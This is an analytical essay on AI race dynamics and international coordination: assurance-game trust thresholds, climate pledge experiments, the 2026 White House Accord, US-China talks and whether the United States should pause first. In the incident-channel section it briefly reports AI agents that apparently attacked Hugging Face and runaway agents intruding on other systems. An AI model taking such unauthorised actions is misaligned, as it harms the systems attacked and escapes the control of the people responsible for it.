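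In other industries, such rewards and penalties can be large enough to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that drug companies, which also profit from being early, avoid such a race because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for their own safety failures. Regulation and liability come from governments and courts, so the comparison supports Amodei's proposed law at least as much as his faith in competition.

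The best evidence for the Race to the Top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google had its own by May 2024, months before the Seoul deadline. The three companies compete for many of the same researchers, so Amodei's account would predict this spread. But government pressure may also explain it. The British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and officials were scrutinizing these three most closely.

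Later changes are harder to reconcile with the claim that safety pledges attract recruits. OpenAI added an escape clause in April 2025, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and by July the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too. If recruits had strongly rewarded such pledges, at least one of the four should have gained by keeping its pledge intact. Perhaps recruits care more about the daily practices they can see at work than about a promise that might never apply.

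Embedded evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI too quickly for pressure from recruits to explain it. Altman promised them within days, before many job candidates could have turned OpenAI down over the issue. Publicity and the fear of legislation are more likely causes. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms someone else sets.

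Customers seem to reward both caution and looser safeguards. Some businesses will pay for a model they can trust, but Amodei has said that competitors won customers from Anthropic by advertising looser biological filters. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down hurts a company competitively. OpenAI wants shared standards so that greater caution does not put a company at a disadvantage, which would be unnecessary if caution reliably attracted enough business to make up for it.

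Amodei partly accepts this. According to UA.News, he argues in his essay defending the Race to the Top that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Competition may well be enough to spread practices that are easy to adopt and visible to outsiders, such as publishing a framework or giving evaluators desks. A six-week delay or a 14-day wait after each new frontier model is harder to adopt, and by early December no competitor had announced plans to copy either.

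Companies already hold much of the data that could test the claim, because most large employers ask candidates why they declined an offer. If OpenAI, Google or Meta published how often, and when, candidates cited a safety practice at Anthropic as their reason, outsiders could check whether they declined before or after that company adopted the same practice.

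## Building trust among many companies and states

Even if a developer convinces one competitor of its good faith, that competitor may still race because it also has to trust everyone else who could overtake it. In 2026, it would have had to trust several American and Chinese companies, as well as the two governments that could help or restrain them.

### Why trust gets harder as the group grows

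In the assurance game, a developer paces if it thinks its one rival is at least 2/3 likely to pace too. Suppose instead that there are six developers, and a single racer spoils the outcome for the rest. If a developer thinks each of the other five is 90% likely to pace, and that they decide independently, it puts the chance that all five pace at 0.9⁵, or 59%. That is below 2/3, so the developer races, although it would pace if any one of them were its only rival.

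For a joint chance of 2/3 among *n* others, it must put the chance for each of them at (2/3)^(1/*n*) or more.

| Number of others | Trust needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 98% |

The least trusted member matters most when a commitment depends on everyone keeping it. If a developer thinks four of its rivals each have a 95% chance of keeping a commitment and a fifth has a 60% chance, the chance that all five keep it is 49%, assuming the chances are independent. Complete certainty about the first four would raise that only to 60%, while raising the fifth to 90% would raise it to 73%. For an American developer, the fifth is likely to be a Chinese company it knows little about, so another reassuring gesture between Anthropic and OpenAI may build less trust in the group as a whole than a modest improvement in what either knows about that company.

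Every member makes the same calculation and has to guess what the others concluded. Six developers form 15 pairs, and if any two developers distrust each other, a third that trusts both should still expect both to race.

A group can keep pacing despite some cheating if a single racer does limited damage. In the earlier example, a developer gets 4 if everyone paces. Suppose racing brings 3 when at least four of the five others pace and 2 otherwise. If a developer is 90% confident that each of the others will pace, pacing is the better choice as long as it still brings about 1.7 when exactly one other races. It might bring that much if the racer is a year behind, but probably not if the racer is the company in second place.

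### One announcement, several audiences

Competitors, investors, legislators and foreign governments want different things from a public commitment. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that addressing more than one audience at once can make a statement more believable. A developer has an incentive to exaggerate a model's delay when talking privately to competitors and to understate it when talking privately to investors, so neither group should believe it. If it has to give both the same figure in public, these incentives can cancel out and leave it no reason to lie.

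The two temptations offset each other only if investors dislike delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's essay, and if the postponement contributed to the rise, the company had no reason to understate it to investors. The October prospectus is better evidence because Anthropic wrote it before knowing how the market would react.

Washington and Beijing are harder to address together. Amodei's assurance that pacing will preserve the American lead appeals to Congress but puts off Chinese officials. Suppose linking pacing to export controls raises the chance that Congress acts from 20% to 40%, but lowers the chance that Beijing reciprocates from 30% to 15%. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 6% either way, so the link makes an international slowdown no more likely.

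A developer could try to send different audiences separate messages, for instance through unofficial meetings between scientists. But then it would no longer be held to a single public statement, and a leaked promise to a foreign government could ruin its standing at home.

### A company's promise and its government's policy

Even a sincere American company can promise China very little by itself, because China has to worry about the most capable American model, whichever company builds it. If Anthropic leads its nearest American competitor by three weeks and delays by six, the American frontier is delayed by three weeks at most, after which the competitor leads.

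The US government could promise more, but President Donald Trump has mostly said the opposite of what Amodei says. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. He told reporters afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said the United States must stay ahead.

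Trump said that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate regulation for safety, though he would not accept any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. His administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks that summer, so it is able to restrain a company. A Chinese official can conclude that Washington will act against a particular danger but will not deliberately slow the whole industry.

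Chinese observers may not distinguish AI companies from the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The researchers treated the abilities of its developer, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, as an extension of American state power. They had some reason to do so, and they have more now that the Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If Beijing thinks this way, it may treat a company's restraint as only weak evidence about Washington, which a hostile speech by an American official may cancel out.

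### What groups do after they pledge

Most proposals for pacing would have each company or country announce what it will do and let others judge the result. Climate negotiators call this pledge and review. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested it in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Groups of participants chose a collective target, and each member pledged an amount and then decided how much to contribute to a common good. Adding a review led groups to set higher targets and members to pledge more, but it had little or no effect on what they contributed.

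That result should worry anyone who relies on published grades of AI companies' safety policies, because a company can improve its grade by rewriting its policy. But the participants were strangers spending small sums, and a company whose customers read the reviews has more to lose.

Pledges worked better in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011), an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni, Astrid Dannenberg, Giorgos Kallis and Andreas Löschel. They put 240 students into groups of six. If a group failed to collect €120 over ten rounds, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever money they had kept. Some groups could make non-binding pledges during the game. In some groups, half the members had less money left than the other half after the opening rounds.

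| Groups that reached the target, out of 10 | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal members | 5 | 7 |
| Unequal members | 2 | 6 |

The experiment had only ten groups in each condition, but the gain among unequal groups was large. Groups tended to succeed when the richer members signalled early that they would contribute more. By analogy, the developers with the longest lead and the most money should move first, and Anthropic's postponement roughly fits that description.

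These students knew exactly how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg varied this certainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Most groups that knew the threshold for avoiding a catastrophe reached it, but cooperation collapsed when groups knew only the range in which the threshold lay, because nobody could tell whether their own contribution would make the difference. AI developers are in the second position, since no one knows at what capability a model becomes too dangerous to build. This is a practical argument for agreeing on some limit, even a rather arbitrary one.

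The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the largest real trial of pledge and review. Countries set their own climate targets, are supposed to strengthen them every five years, and face no penalty for missing them. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries fully carried out their pledges, and by 2.8°C under their existing policies. At the time of the agreement, the projection was 3 to 3.5°C. Both pledges and policies have improved since then, but the policies still fall well short of the pledges. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain some of the improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much of the rest the agreement caused.

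Countries were also late in submitting new climate targets under the Paris Agreement. The targets were due on 10 February 2025, coincidentally the same day AI companies' safety frameworks were due under the Seoul commitments. About a dozen of some 195 parties met the climate deadline, a far worse record than the companies'. The United States, which had already left the agreement once and rejoined, left again in January 2026.

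The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of consumption had ratified it, so early members would not be bound alone. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join and comply. An AI agreement could copy both features, perhaps by restricting access to advanced chips. But industry soon found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, and a company that gives up the most capable AI has nothing similar to sell instead.

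### The arrangements of late 2026

Governments and companies had agreed on four loose arrangements by December 2026, and Britain had proposed a fifth.

| Arrangement | What it asks | Who is in it | What anyone can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Six American companies | Auditor reports to the company's own board | Nothing in law |
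| Incident channel | Alerts about serious AI incidents | US and China | Whether an alert came, once the incident is known | Nothing announced |
| AI dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits | US and China | Whether officials meet | Nothing announced |
| Understanding on military AI | Human involvement in major military decisions | US and China | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
| G20 compact | Terms not agreed | G20 members, if they accept | Not agreed | Not agreed |

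None of them calls for slowing AI development. They could still build trust for a later agreement to slow down if their members act in ways that a member only pretending to be committed would not.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. They promised controls that should track what models can do, including in cybersecurity and biology, and stop models from unintentionally hacking into other systems. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign. It is unclear whether they refused or were not asked.

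A developer that did not intend to keep its commitments would have signed the accord as readily as a sincere one. Trump called the accord "morally" binding and stressed that the industry would police itself, and The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* found the document thin on details. The most useful promise for a rival is the outside auditor, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the terms that Hindustan Times lists do not require anyone to publish the reports. The commitments also depend on the people who signed them staying in their jobs, and Huang left Nvidia within two months.

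The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may later become law. Regular meetings would let competitors learn what the others consider normal practice, which is useful in an assurance game. They also raise a legal question, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually agree legally on how to test a product for safety, but an agreement to postpone their products or limit how fast they improve looks much more like a cartel.

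A president's signature does not protect an agreement from antitrust law, because only Congress can grant an exemption. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices pointed out that federal officials had known of the scheme. The Supreme Court held that official approval without authority from Congress gave them no immunity. The court also rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. It refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe.

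Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint pause, but it is a poor reason for a developer to refuse every pause of its own. A developer can decide on its own to slow down and say so, as Anthropic did, though a public invitation to competitors to do the same needs careful drafting. Developers can also ask the Justice Department to say in advance that it will not challenge a particular plan, though that would not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies that come with a defence against antitrust claims. A compulsory waiting period of the kind Amodei wants would be simplest, since companies that obey a law have not agreed on anything with each other.

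### The American and Chinese channel and dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote that the next exchange would occur "by" November and the Chinese wrote "in" November.

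Reports confirm that that exchange was planned, but none has confirmed that it took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month and urged the two sides to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange, although it was not a working session of officials.

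Outsiders should infer little if the meeting slipped by a few weeks, because the two delegations also handle tariffs and had just finished a summit. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead both the AI and trade talks, which gives the AI dialogue senior attention but also allows either side to offer or withhold progress on AI to get something on trade. A concession made for that reason is not evidence of how a government sees the danger.

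ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This is a sensible small step because each country gains from the other's testing, even if they trust each other very little, and neither has to slow down.

The incident channel could do more, depending on details that neither government has published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher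 LaRoche wonders how either government would convince the other that an attack by runaway agents was not deliberate.

A government's claim that an attack was an accident is more credible if it comes before the other side discovers the attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident once it was discovered, but would be much less likely to send a warning beforehand, because the warning would spoil the attack. Suppose that the side under attack considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely, and that a government would send an early alert in 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks. An early alert would then raise the probability of an accident to 92%, and silence would lower it to 30%. Having a channel for alerts is therefore also risky, because once both sides expect them, a government that stayed silent because it did not know what its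 own companies' agents were doing would look guilty. Even the company may not know at first; OpenAI took days to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

A direct line between rivals also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such calls.

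The understanding reached in Shenzhen is looser still. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If both sides confirm the new understanding, it would extend that principle beyond nuclear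 weapons.

Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent saw no contradiction between the restrictions and the agreement on military AI, because he regards the AI race and military safeguards as separate matters. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed arms agreements while competing with each other, but those agreements covered the weapons in which they were competing. So far, the agreement between Trump and Xi does not cover the race for more capable AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, and that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely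 in the foreseeable future.

### The British proposal for a G20 compact

Britain, which holds the G20 presidency for 2027, has proposed an AI compact among G20 members. The group includes the United States, China, the European Union, India and most other large economies, so it contains nearly every government with a leading AI developer to regulate. It also includes Japan and, through the EU, the Netherlands, which supply chip-making machines and would be left out of a bilateral deal.

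The G20 decides by consensus, has no permanent staff and cannot punish a member. In 2009 its leaders promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term. Some reviews followed, including one in which the United States and China examined each other's subsidies and published the results in 2016. This shows that the two countries can accept mutual inspection on a moderately sensitive subject. But large subsidies persisted, and in 2022, when energy prices soared, the International Energy Agency estimated that subsidies for fossil fuel consumption worldwide had passed $1 trillion for the first time.

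In February 2025, around 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration at the Paris AI summit, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance. A compact that reads much like that declaration would therefore suggest to other governments that Britain wanted a diplomatic success more than a rule. A compact with a few precise duties, such as reporting serious incidents within a fixed number of days, would be easier to check but harder to get 20 governments to accept. It might work better to begin with the governments willing to sign and set a minimum number of members for the compact to take effect, as the Montreal Protocol did.

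### Should the United States pause first?

If no agreement is near, one country can still move first and hope that others follow. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should do so, and Amodei disagrees.

The group's case depends on how long safety will take. Lifland expects the work to take many more years than the American lead over China will last, so the United States needs China's agreement. But Beijing has little reason to negotiate seriously with a government that says it intends to win. A pause in AI research would be hard to fake, because a government seeking dominance would be giving up what it wanted. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 15% chance that Washington wants mutual restraint. If a government that wants restraint has a 50% chance of pausing and one that doesn't has a 5% chance, a pause would raise Beijing's estimate to 64%.

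The proposal has some political support, but almost none in the White House. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, calling for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence.

Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He holds that the risk depends on developers' choices and that good choices can make it very small. If so, a slower pace at home may give developers enough time, and a halt would delay cures for diseases to gain safety that careful work would have provided anyway. One could add in his support that the United States can slow down without falling behind only because it has a lead, and that it can use that lead only once. If it uses three months of the lead trying to persuade Beijing, American laboratories can't use those months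 later to work on a newly found safety problem, and the months are wasted if Beijing doesn't respond.

Much of the disagreement is about what a deal with China is worth. Suppose a pause does the United States 2 units of harm and an international deal to slow down brings 10 units of benefit. The pause is then justified if it raises the chance of a deal by more than 20 percentage points. If careful work at home would already remove most of the danger, a deal might add only 2 units, and even a pause that was certain to produce one would only break even. Lifland notes that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination, which is consistent with believing that careful work at home would remove most of the danger. Neither Lifland nor Amodei has shown how long alignment will take, and the other arguments depend heavily on that.

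Unilateral restraint has had mixed results. The United States kept testing during the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests because it did not want a test ban. But Gorbachev quickly matched President Bush's 1991 withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, which Moscow also wanted to reduce. The success of an American pause would therefore depend on what Chinese leaders already want, and a short pause could help to find out. Washington could halt the largest training runs for 30 days, name a specific act by China that would extend the halt, and resume training if China did not act. If the American lead were nine months, this would use up a ninth of it. A month might be too short to persuade a suspicious government, but Washington would learn much more from it than from further talks.

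### What American signals Beijing could believe

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, addresses a related problem, how to treat a promise not to use AI to threaten a rival's survival. It does not cover pauses or agreements not to build superintelligence. Patell and Guest worry that China or Russia might attack first if either believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely.

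Their hardest case is when rivals are certain that America alone will get this power. Spending money or effort now then proves almost nothing about America's intentions because of the power shift problem, in which an aggressive government would spend just as much and wait until it was dominant. By the same reasoning, if Washington paused but could resume at will, Beijing would learn little about how America would behave once dominant. The pause would still have the separate benefit of postponing that dominance.

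Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure, as they are in reality. Beijing might put the chance that such an advantage is technically possible at 30%, the chance that America would then get it first at 50%, and the chance that America would use it to destroy the Chinese state at 20%. Multiplied together, these estimates give a 3% risk that America destroys the Chinese state this way. If Beijing would consider a preventive war only above 2%, American restraint would have to lower the last estimate from 20% to about 13%, which requires far less than proving good intentions. Rivals may also need reassurance for only a few years if they expect to catch up.

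They suggest combining several measures, each too weak alone:

- Official and unofficial talks, which are cheap talk at first but let each side notice if the other's aims change.
- Respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that define how American AI systems should behave.
- Fuller reports to Congress on secret weapons programmes that use AI, and a stronger role for Congress before any first strike.
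- Senior officials whose careers show caution about using force.

Some of these measures could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were close. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify rules about what a model will refuse to do, since anyone who holds the model's weights can cheaply retrain it. To be reassured, Beijing would have to believe that the models it knows about are harmless and that America has no others in a secret data centre.

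A more speculative idea is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that America would lose by breaking its word. Money would not work well, because a country with powerful AI might soon be rich enough not to miss it, or could behave until it got the money back. Patell and Guest prefer chips. America could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for ordinary work, and the host could seize or destroy them if America attacked. If an aggressive government valued the chips at 200 and a successful attack at 1,000, the threat of losing the chips would deter it only if it thought its chance of success was below 20%. Patell and Guest think America is very unlikely to accept such a constraint today, and are not sure that it should.

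Patell and Guest expect some Americans to object that reassuring an adversary is a concession. They reply that the United States would do it for its own sake, to avoid a war that would be terrible even if it won. They note that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have designed them to win. The Chinese response to calls for a slowdown suggests that an effort at reassurance would have to begin with the chip controls. Officials in Beijing objected less to caution than to an American plan for caution that kept China short of chips, and the measures Patell and Guest propose would leave those controls in place.
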